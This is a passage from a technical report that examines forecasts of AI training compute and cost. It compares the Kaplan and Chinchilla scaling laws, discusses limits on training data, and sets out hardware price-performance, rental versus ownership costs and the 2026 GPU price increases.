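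The constants are another source of error. When Kaplan and colleagues fitted the effects of size and data separately instead of together, they got α_D = 0.095, N_c = 8.8 × 10¹³ and D_c = 5.4 × 10¹³. Finnveden reports that his compute estimates are 2 to 5 times larger with these values. The derivation above gives increases within that range, by a factor of 2.4 at a loss of 1.8, 3.9 at 1.0 and 4.4 at 0.85. Both sets of constants describe the same experiments, so he treats the difference as a lower bound on his uncertainty.

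The choice of benchmark curve matters so much because the exponent is −22.9, so a 10% lower target loss requires 11 times as much compute. The table below applies the formula to the losses from the earlier example, in which a straight line and a sigmoid passed through the same two invented scores.

| Target score | Compute relative to GPT-3, straight line | Compute relative to GPT-3, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
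| 0.80 | 60 times | 160 times |
| 0.90 | 800 times | 29,000 times |
| 0.95 | 3,000 times | 4.5 million times |

At a target of 0.95, the two curves differ by a factor of 1,500. Finnveden had real data with more than two points, but a gap this large helps explain why he called anything from three to six orders of magnitude possible.

### The Chinchilla law

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published results from more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

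DeepMind tested the new scaling law by training a model called Chinchilla. It used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. In a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP, a model of the optimal size under the new law (2.8 billion parameters) also reached a lower loss than one of the optimal size under Kaplan's compute law (4.7 billion).

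Finnveden's forecast was less exposed to this correction than it might seem. Because he had distrusted the compute law beyond a trillion parameters, his own rule already increased the amount of text faster:

| Rule | Growth in parameters for 10 times the compute | Growth in tokens for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's compute law | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Finnveden's minimum of 6ND | 3.8 times | 2.7 times |
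| Chinchilla | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

A reader who overlaid the published graphs in 2022 estimated that the Chinchilla split would achieve with 10²⁵ FLOP what had previously needed 10²⁷. Finnveden objected that this estimate overlooked the contradiction between Kaplan's laws, which his forecast had already allowed for. He did expect Chinchilla to bring a given benchmark score closer, which can also be counted as an algorithmic gain.

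The Chinchilla scaling law raises the compute estimate in forecasts that start from the number of parameters, such as Ajeya Cotra's, because it increases the amount of text needed to train a model of a given size. When Finnveden put the Chinchilla ratio into his replica of her model, the median compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The two forecasts had roughly agreed on parameters in 2020, but the new law moved their compute estimates in opposite directions.

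*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only for minimising the loss with a fixed training budget. Developers often depart from it by training a smaller model for much longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. They therefore pay more for training than a forecast of the minimum cost would suggest.

### Converting one loss into the other

The Chinchilla paper has its own formula for the loss:

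$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The sum of these two penalties is the reducible loss.

Putting a loss from Finnveden's graph straight into this formula would give a meaningless result. Kaplan's formulas have no floor, so they allow a loss of 1.06, which is impossible under this formula. The two teams also used different text and split it into tokens differently, with vocabularies of 50,257 tokens at OpenAI and 32,000 at DeepMind. Loss is an average per token. If one method splits the same text into 10% more tokens, the same total uncertainty is spread over more of them, and the loss is 9% lower even though the model is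 no better. In Finnveden's compute formula, that difference would look like a ninefold increase in compute.

When he updated his graphs in 2023, Finnveden therefore dropped the floor and used only

$$\text{reducible loss} = 406.4\,N^{-0.34} + 410.7\,D^{-0.28}$$

To place a model on this scale, one can simply put in its parameters and tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss |
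|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 0.312 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |

About four fifths of GPT-3's reducible loss comes from its limited training data, so even a much larger model trained on the same 300 billion tokens could have removed at most the remaining fifth.

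Finnveden didn't use this direct method for the GPT-3 family, because he doubted that OpenAI's training settings were good enough for the smallest models to benefit from 300 billion tokens. Instead, he took each model's measured loss, used Kaplan's laws to find the smallest number of parameters and tokens that would produce it, and put those numbers into the Chinchilla formula. This assumes that the OpenAI and DeepMind teams were about equally good at training models when they used the split that Kaplan's laws recommend. The choice of method changes the compute-equivalent position of GPT-3 by a factor of about 1.6 and that of the smallest models by about 4, which changes the slope of the benchmark curve that he then extends.

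### What went wrong in the two laws

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with Kaplan's law to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan's team hadn't matched this decline to the length of each run.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation. They first reproduced the older result and then corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. In each case they measured the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, which describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. On one of their two datasets, the results were:

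| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising | 0.60 |
| Also matching the decline in the learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

The last row matches Chinchilla with no decline in the learning rate, so that decline can't have been the main cause. The long warm-up was a more serious problem. Small models had to train on extra text just to get past it, which exaggerated how much data they needed. The effect was weaker for large models.

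Kaplan's published exponent was 0.73, not 0.84, because his team had already corrected for batch size (the number of tokens processed in each training step). Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50 to Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters, which link the model's internal numbers to its vocabulary, out of the parameter count. Embeddings are a small share of the parameters in a large model, but they can be half the total or more in a very small one. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial results for models of Kaplan's sizes, left the embeddings out of the count, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

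The two explanations overlap, since both involve parameters that Kaplan's team didn't count. But Porian and colleagues found that counting better was not enough on its own to correct the error in their setup. Under either explanation, the error came largely from extrapolating from small models. Finnveden extrapolated further than Kaplan's team, so his forecast could have the same kind of error.

The Chinchilla formula had problems of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's graphs and fitted the formula again. They obtained

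$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The published constants fitted the recovered data badly for two reasons. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as the original team later confirmed. For a model like Chinchilla, the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods and the 20 that DeepMind itself chose. The new fit gives about 20, so the Chinchilla paper's main advice still holds. But Finnveden's conversion used the faulty formula, with the rounded exponents.

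Both formulas remain approximations. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Chinchilla fitting procedure as widely used. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both forms to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then applied them to runs with other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla form explained 78% of the variation in loss and Kaplan's form 50%. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the two. On one large set of runs, its error for models larger than those in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. For the most distant predictions, which are the only kind Finnveden makes, its error was barely lower (2.32 against 2.46).

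### How much a small error in the target costs

If developers always choose the best split, the Chinchilla form makes the reducible loss a power of compute:

$$\text{reducible loss} \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Here α is the exponent of N and β the exponent of D. With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, γ is about 0.15. Besiroglu and colleagues' values give 0.18. The difference looks minor, but it matters once a forecast covers several orders of magnitude:

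| Reducible loss | Extra compute, published exponents | Extra compute, refitted exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| Half | 91 times | 49 times |
| A quarter | 8,300 times | 2,400 times |
| An eighth | 760,000 times | 120,000 times |

A 10% error in the target therefore nearly doubles or halves the training cost. With the published exponents, Finnveden's likely range of 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute corresponds to cutting the reducible loss to between a sixth and an eighth of GPT-3's. For reductions that large, using the refitted exponents instead changes the compute estimate by a factor of five or six, which is more than half of the tenfold cost reduction he expected from a decade of cheaper hardware.

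The elevenfold increase in compute under Kaplan's law is for lowering the total loss by 10%, so it doesn't conflict with this figure. In the Chinchilla formula, GPT-3's total loss is 2.00, of which 0.31 is reducible. Lowering the total by 10% would remove almost two thirds of the reducible part and take about 800 times as much compute.

The floor is another source of uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Suppose a developer wants a total loss of 1.92, which is 0.10 above the floor. If the floor is one standard error higher, at 1.85, the target is only 0.07 above it and requires about 7 times as much compute. If the floor is 1.79, the target requires about a quarter as much. This calculation holds the other constants fixed, whereas refitting would adjust them and offset some of the change. Still, a small error in the floor can greatly change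 the compute forecast for a loss close to it, which is why Finnveden was wise to work with the reducible loss once he had a formula for it.

### Whether there is enough text

All of these formulas assume that developers can get as many tokens as they want. In 2020 the largest public collection of text was Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, which held a little over a trillion usable tokens by Finnveden's estimate. He considered several ways to find more:

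- Google's search index might contain 10 to 100 times as many words as Common Crawl, though the additional pages would probably be of lower quality.
- Google had scanned more than 40 million books. At 90,000 words each, they would supply about 4 trillion words of good text.
- Speech on YouTube might add another trillion words. Training on the video itself could add far more data, but with less information per byte.
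- Some companies could use private emails and documents, if they wanted to.

He concluded that developers could probably get at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl, or about 10 trillion tokens. He would have been surprised if useful data ran out completely beyond that. The tenfold penalty he allowed for worse data is a guess. If a token of poor text is a tenth as useful as a token of good text, a model needs ten times as many tokens to get the same result, so its training compute, 6ND, rises tenfold.

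By Finnveden's own formula, reaching the minimum of 6ND at 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute requires about 40 to 110 trillion tokens. That is 4 to 11 times what he thought developers could probably get, so the penalty could apply before then. The shortage is worse under the Chinchilla ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal model needs 21 trillion tokens if it has a trillion parameters and 216 trillion if it has 10 trillion. If tokens keep growing with the square root of compute, Finnveden's range would require roughly 340 trillion to 1,100 trillion. A better split between parameters and tokens also lowers the compute needed for a given loss, so developers might not need that much compute, but they would still need many times more text than Common Crawl contained.

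They could also train on the same text several times. Kaplan's size-and-data law assumes as many passes as are useful, and it implies that repetition can lower the loss only so far. With a trillion distinct tokens, even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.35. With 10 trillion the limit is 1.06, the loss at which the sigmoid in the illustrative example gives a score of 0.90. Repetition alone would therefore not have been enough for a near-maximum score on that curve. But the law was fitted to datasets of at most 23 billion tokens, so the limit at 10 trillion is an extrapolation of more than 400-fold.

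The Chinchilla formula doesn't cover the effect of repeating data, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that made less than one full pass over their data and left repeated passes to future work. Chinchilla's own training did include some repetition, with 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, about 1.2 over its main collection of web pages, and three quarters of a pass over its books. Developers can repeat a small, good source like Wikipedia a few times with little risk. The forecast would require them to repeat most of their text or accept worse text, and Finnveden's tenfold allowance has to cover both possibilities.

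## From compute to dollars, and the effect of cheaper hardware

The scaling laws give a number of operations, and the remaining step is to price them. Developers usually count chip use in hours, so price-performance, the P in the cost formula, depends on how much a chip computes in an hour and what that hour costs:

$$P = \frac{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600}{\text{price of a chip-hour}}$$

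The peak is the maximum speed in the manufacturer's specification. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

### The price of computation in 2026

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is a good example. Newer chips are faster, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) notes that training workloads can still get their best price-performance on H100s. Epoch AI's price and performance data imply that the chip's peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

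*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports a measured utilisation of 48% for BLOOM, an open language model about as large as GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumed a more cautious 35% for all its training runs. Customers of neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

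At 48% utilisation, an H100 performs 10¹⁵ × 0.48 × 3600, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At $2.74 an hour, that is 6.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At 35% utilisation, it is 4.6 × 10¹⁷.

At Finnveden's 2020 price of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-3's training run would cost $1.3 million. At the late-2026 H100 price, the same run would cost $500,000 to $690,000, so computation is only about 1.9 to 2.6 times cheaper than Finnveden assumed it was in 2020.

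The result depends heavily on the price used. SemiAnalysis puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October 2026. The neocloud Nebius has charged $4.50 for on-demand use since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

| H100 price | Per hour | FLOP per dollar, 35% to 48% utilisation | Compared with Finnveden's price |
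|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 7.4 to 10 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 to 4.2 times |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | 5.4 to 7.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 to 3.1 times |
| Neocloud transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | 4.6 to 6.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 to 2.6 times |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | 3.6 to 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 to 2.0 times |
| Nebius on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | 2.8 to 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 to 1.6 times |

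Finnveden's starting estimate of FLOP per dollar was optimistic for a cloud customer. He took a figure from the appendix of Ajeya Cotra's draft report and doubled it because he thought transformers use chips efficiently. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, used Google's advertised price for its TPU v3, one of the most cost-efficient chips then available. On that chip, a petaFLOPS-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations) cost about $450, which is 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This figure assumes that the chip always runs at its peak speed, but it is still lower than Finnveden's.

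On that basis Lohn and Musser priced GPT-3's training at $1.65 million, though they thought about $4.6 million was probably more accurate. The higher figure implies only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. Compared with that rate, renting computation has become 7 to 9 times cheaper. Finnveden's price is still the right starting point for measuring how far hardware has moved the forecast, since all his dollar figures are based on it. But his price was optimistic, which explains part of the apparent slowness of progress since 2020.

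### Renting and owning

Large developers often own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company, so a public rental rate can overstate what they pay. For an owner, the cost of a training run is electricity plus a share of the hardware's purchase price. That share, called the amortised cost, depends on how fast the hardware loses value.

Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%, because newer chips offer more computation for the same money. They charge a training run for the value that the hardware loses while the run uses it:

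$$\text{hardware cost} \approx \text{value per chip at the start} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8760} \times 0.14 \ln 10$$

The number 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The value per chip is the price of the chip alone multiplied by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by another 1.23 to cover the network between servers.

These factors raise the cost of an H100 from Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 to about $52,000. If training starts a year after the purchase, the hardware is worth about $38,000 by then, and each chip-hour costs $1.40. Including energy, which averages 9% of the total, raises this to about $1.54. A dollar then buys 0.8 to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 3.4 to 4.7 times Finnveden's figure.

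Other accounting rules give very different hourly costs for the same chip. If the owner writes off the $52,000 evenly over two years, the replacement time that Epoch AI assumed in 2023, the hardware costs $3.00 an hour. If the owner writes it off over six years, it costs $1.00 an hour. Two companies could therefore train the same model on the same chips and truthfully report hardware costs that differ by a factor of three.

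The rental price is arguably also the right one to use when the developer owns the hardware, because a company that could rent out its H100s at $2.74 an hour gives up that income when it trains on them. On this view, the $1.54 reflects what the company paid for the hardware in the past, while $2.74 is what using it costs now. The two figures are usually closer than they were in 2026, when rents rose on chips that owners had bought earlier.

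Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as amortised costs. Few developers have published enough information to check either method. For BLOOM, the cost inferred from the size of the grant and the final run's share of energy use is about $1.2 million, between the cloud estimate of $2 million and the amortised estimate of $0.8 to 0.9 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the cost inferred from the company's logbook is $1.98 million, above both the cloud estimate of $1.5 million and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. For amortised costs on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate.

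In their data, buying the hardware for a training run costs 10 to 100 times as much as the run's amortised cost, because a run uses up only a small part of a chip's life. This difference matters for Finnveden's comparison between training costs and Google's cash reserves. The low end of his likely range, 100,000 times GPT-3's compute, would occupy 7.6 million H100s for 100 days at 48% utilisation. Renting the chips at $2.74 an hour each would cost $50 billion, while buying them with their servers and network would cost about $400 billion.

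No one could rent that many chips at the market price. Buying the chips alone would cost nearly $200 billion, more than three times what buyers spent on the AI chips in Epoch AI's data in the last quarter of 2025. The hourly price is what it costs to rent one more chip, and a customer who wanted millions would drive it up. Finnveden's dollar figures for the largest models therefore assume that the industry has had time to grow large enough to supply them.

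### Experiments, failed runs and staff

Training costs quoted for a model often cover only the final run. Before that run, developers train smaller models, test settings and abandon failed attempts. Afterwards, they fine-tune and evaluate the model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

Only a few cases were available for estimating how much experimentation adds to the final training run. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 used about 14% as much compute as the full model, which is certainly too low as an estimate of all its experiments. BLOOM's developers used about 63% of their compute on smaller models. The OPT team estimated its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. By one estimate, there was half as much experimentation as training across Meta's AI infrastructure.

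Staff are the other large item. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole development, including the pay of researchers, engineers and managers:

| Share of total development cost | Including staff equity | Excluding staff equity |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development staff | 29 to 49% | 19 to 33% |
| Computing hardware | 47 to 64% | 61 to 76% |
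| Energy | 2 to 6% | 2 to 7% |

The staff figures are rough, because the researchers had to infer working hours from lists of contributors. For most models, they assumed that each listed person spent between 5% and 80% of full time on the project. They also left out data-centre buildings, operations staff, interest on loans and the cost of acquiring data.

These shares give an idea of how much the cost formula leaves out. If experiments raise compute by a factor of 2.2 and staff account for 29 to 49% of the total cost, developing a model costs about three to four times as much as its final run. For GPT-3, that raises the cost from $1.3 million to $4 to 6 million. The same multiplier probably doesn't apply to a $100 billion run, where it would imply spending at least $90 billion on staff. The staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but Cottier and colleagues warn against extending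 this to future models.

GPT-3 also provides a check on Finnveden's starting price. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million. Dividing by 2.2 leaves about $1.8 million for the final run, not far from the $1.3 million implied by Finnveden's price. His 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar was therefore reasonable for a company with its own hardware, though ordinary cloud customers paid more.

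### How fast spending has grown

Finnveden's target is a fixed level of performance, so cheaper hardware directly reduces the cost of reaching it. But developers have mostly used cheaper hardware to train larger models, while also raising their budgets. Cottier and colleagues measured the growth in training costs for 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The amortised cost of the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs calculated from cloud prices grew almost as fast, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The growth factor rose to about 3 a year when they excluded models trained on Google's own chips, whose costs they had to estimate.

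On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of these final runs, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Energy has remained a small part of the cost partly because chips have become more energy-efficient every year. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* puts the improvement for leading AI chips at about 40% a year.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which models are included. An earlier Epoch AI study, from 2023, covered 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found that training costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1 times. For the largest systems since late 2015, it found growth of only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6 times. The study had picked these large systems because they stood out above the general trend, and early ones, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, were so far above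 it that later models looked cheap by comparison. Cottier and colleagues also got a flatter trend when they tried a similar selection rule. They preferred to use the ten largest models at each date, because that selection depends less on which other models are in the database.

The two studies imply different dates for when anyone might spend the sums in Finnveden's forecast. If the cost of the most expensive run grows 2.4 times a year, it reaches $1 billion around the start of 2027 and would reach $100 billion in 2032. The best guess in the 2023 study was that growth would slow to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. On that basis, a run would cost 1% of American GDP, or $233 billion, in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. Simply continuing the study's faster trend gave 2032.

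Over five years, growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies spending by 80, while hardware that improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year becomes only 5 times cheaper. Larger budgets have therefore contributed more to the growth in training compute than cheaper hardware has. Lohn and Musser extended the pre-2020 trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, until a single training run cost more than US GDP. At constant prices, that happens in June 2026. If computation per dollar doubles every four years, it happens only five months later. They rightly concluded that the growth in compute would have to slow down.

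### The rates available in 2020

How much cheaper hardware would become was an open question when Finnveden wrote his forecast, and the historical record supported very different answers. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* lists five rates:

- Over the previous 40 to 50 years, computation had become ten times cheaper every 3 to 4 years.
- Over the previous 12 years, it had become ten times cheaper only once.
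- That figure uses the prices of chips at their release. With the prices at which chips were actually selling over the previous 9 years, a tenfold improvement would take 17 years.
- Fused multiply-add operations, which combine a multiplication with an addition and do most of the work in a neural network, had become about ten times cheaper in 5 years.
- Cotra's best guess for the future was a tenfold fall every 8 to 9 years.

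If a tenfold improvement takes T years, prices fall by a factor of 10^(t/T) in t years. The last column below applies each rate to a training run that costs $100 billion at the start.

| Time for a tenfold improvement | Factor after 5 years | Factor after 10 years | Cost of a $100 billion run after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 years | 18 to 46 | 320 to 2,200 | $0.05 to 0.3 billion |
| 5 years | 10 | 100 | $1 billion |
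| 8 to 9 years | 3.6 to 4.2 | 13 to 18 | $6 to 8 billion |
| 12 years | 2.6 | 6.8 | $15 billion |
| 17 years | 2.0 | 3.9 | $26 billion |

The slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of more than 500 after ten years. Finnveden allowed for about a tenfold improvement over 5 to 10 years, which fits Cotra's guess and the rate for specialised operations. That is too optimistic if either of the slower trends continues, and much too pessimistic if the old long-run trend returns. He thought progress could plausibly be faster than Cotra guessed, since designers could specialise chips further for deep learning, but he pointed out that growth from specialisation can't go on forever.

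Cheaper hardware also reduces the cost of using a model, though by less if developers spend the savings on training a larger one. Suppose that computation becomes ten times cheaper and a developer uses ten times as much for training. Under Finnveden's scaling rule, the model has 3.8 times as many parameters, so each word takes 3.8 times as much computation to generate, at a tenth of the price per unit of computation. The cost per word therefore falls by a factor of 2.7.

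### What a dollar has bought since 2020

Cotra's guess fits most of the later data well. Epoch AI's 2023 study used a trend from 470 GPUs in which price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years, or improved tenfold every 8.3 years.

The chips developers have used for large models give a similar result. The table below uses prices and speeds from Cottier and colleagues and Epoch AI, and all speeds are for 16-bit numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s.

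| Chip | Price | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | $5,699 (2016) | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10⁹ |
| V100 | $11,458 (2018) | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| A100 | $15,000 (2020) | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| H100 | $30,000 (2023) | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| H100 | $26,000 (2025) | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ |

Performance per dollar improved 3.5-fold from the V100 in 2018 to the H100 in 2025, a rate of tenfold in about 13 years. But most buyers had moved on from the H100 by 2025. Epoch AI rates the GB200, from Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell line, at 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. Using the GB200 as the endpoint gives a 6.2-fold improvement, or tenfold in a little under 9 years.

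Epoch AI's most recent estimate shows faster improvement. Epoch divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes 5.8 years. The figure without the inflation adjustment, which is the fairer comparison for a price in 2020 dollars, is 45% a year, or tenfold in 6.2 years.

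Three years is a short period for measuring a trend that moves in jumps. Until mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6% a year, because nearly everyone was buying H100s and their price barely changed. It then grew by about 100% a year, the fastest rate in decades, as Blackwell chips replaced them. A forecast therefore depends heavily on which part of the period it uses. The period also ends soon after a new generation of chips arrived, so its average growth rate is higher than if it had ended a year before the next one.

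The price of computing power depends on who is buying as well as when. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much. But Google and Amazon design these chips themselves, so the comparison uses what they pay their manufacturers, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of production) was about 75% in the quarter to October 2026. If that margin applied to the H100, the chip would cost about $6,500 to make, and a buyer who paid only that would get four times as much performance per dollar. Much of the TPU's advantage may therefore come from avoiding Nvidia's margin. Competition that cut the margin to 50% would halve the chip's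 price without any technical progress.

### Gains from lower precision

Part of the progress in AI chips comes from less precise arithmetic. Chips traditionally stored each number in 32 bits for AI work. Using 16 bits halves the memory each number takes and lets the chip process numbers faster. Neural networks tolerate some imprecision, so developers can often use the shorter format without harming the model.

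Lohn and Musser argued that almost all hardware progress since 2017 had come from lower-precision arithmetic, which they expected to reach its limits soon. Cloud prices for GPUs had stayed flat, and the A100 offered just 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than the V100. Nvidia's newest processors trained models two to three times faster than those of 2017, but Lohn and Musser attributed this speedup to lower precision.

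Their own rental prices support a more favourable conclusion. At 16 bits and full utilisation, the V100 at $2.48 an hour gives 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and the A100 at $2.94 gives 3.8 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 with 16-bit numbers, so for a developer who did the same, the A100 doubled the compute per dollar with no further loss of precision. The improvement came from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which Nvidia had sped up far more than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

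On the V100, the original jump was roughly eightfold, from a peak of about 15 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 32 bits to 125 × 10¹² at 16 bits. Halving the length of the numbers accounts for a factor of two if speed rises in proportion, and tensor cores account for the remaining factor of four. Developers could make this change only once, and GPT-3's cost in 2020 already reflected it. The P100 had no tensor cores, which is why price-performance more than tripled in the two years between it and the V100. Changes of this kind account for much of the tenfold gain in five years that Finnveden listed for specialised operations.

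Later data make it easier to separate the two effects. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score in both formats, so Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year excludes the ordinary benefit of shorter numbers. The adjustment isn't perfect, since halving the number of bits can more than double a chip's speed, and a training run gets that extra speed only if it uses the shorter format. But most of the growth since 2023 must have other causes. Rahman likewise found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that, before counting the further gains from new number formats, speed at 16 bits has grown by 36% a year, mainly because manufacturers fit more transistors on each chip and design chips for AI workloads.

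Developers who now train at 16-bit precision could still move to 8 bits and then 4. If speed rises in proportion, each step doubles the operations per dollar, for a factor of four in all. The cost of reaching a given loss falls by the same factor only if the model learns equally well from each token at lower precision. If it needs more training to make up for rounding errors, the extra compute cancels part of the saving.

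### The shortage of 2026

All the rates above assume that better chips make computation cheaper for users, but chips became more expensive to rent during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. One-year contracts fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in early 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, as is normal for an ageing chip. By April 2026 the range was back up to $2.10–2.70, and on-demand chips had been sold out since February.

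SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal to both demand and supply. AI companies needed far more chips to serve their customers, especially for agents that write software and for image and video generation. Meanwhile, contract prices for two common types of computer memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, and server manufacturers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some operators delayed or cancelled new data centres because they would no longer earn enough, so the chips planned for them never reached the rental market. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

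Rental prices kept rising in the second half of the year. Since January, rents had risen 160% for the H200 (an H100 with more memory), 120% for Blackwell's B200 and 35% for the H100, according to data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive Colette Kress said that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips at up to twice the original rate, Observer reported.

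Rental prices have risen most for some of the better chips, which reduces the savings a new generation usually brings. On Nebius's price list, a B200 costs 1.9 times as much per hour as an H100, so it makes training cheaper only if it does more than 1.9 times as much useful work per hour. In late November the B200's implied rental price was $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, it would have to do about 3.5 times as much work as an H100 rented at the October transaction price of $2.74 to break even. The two prices come from different indices and dates, so the true ratio could well be lower.

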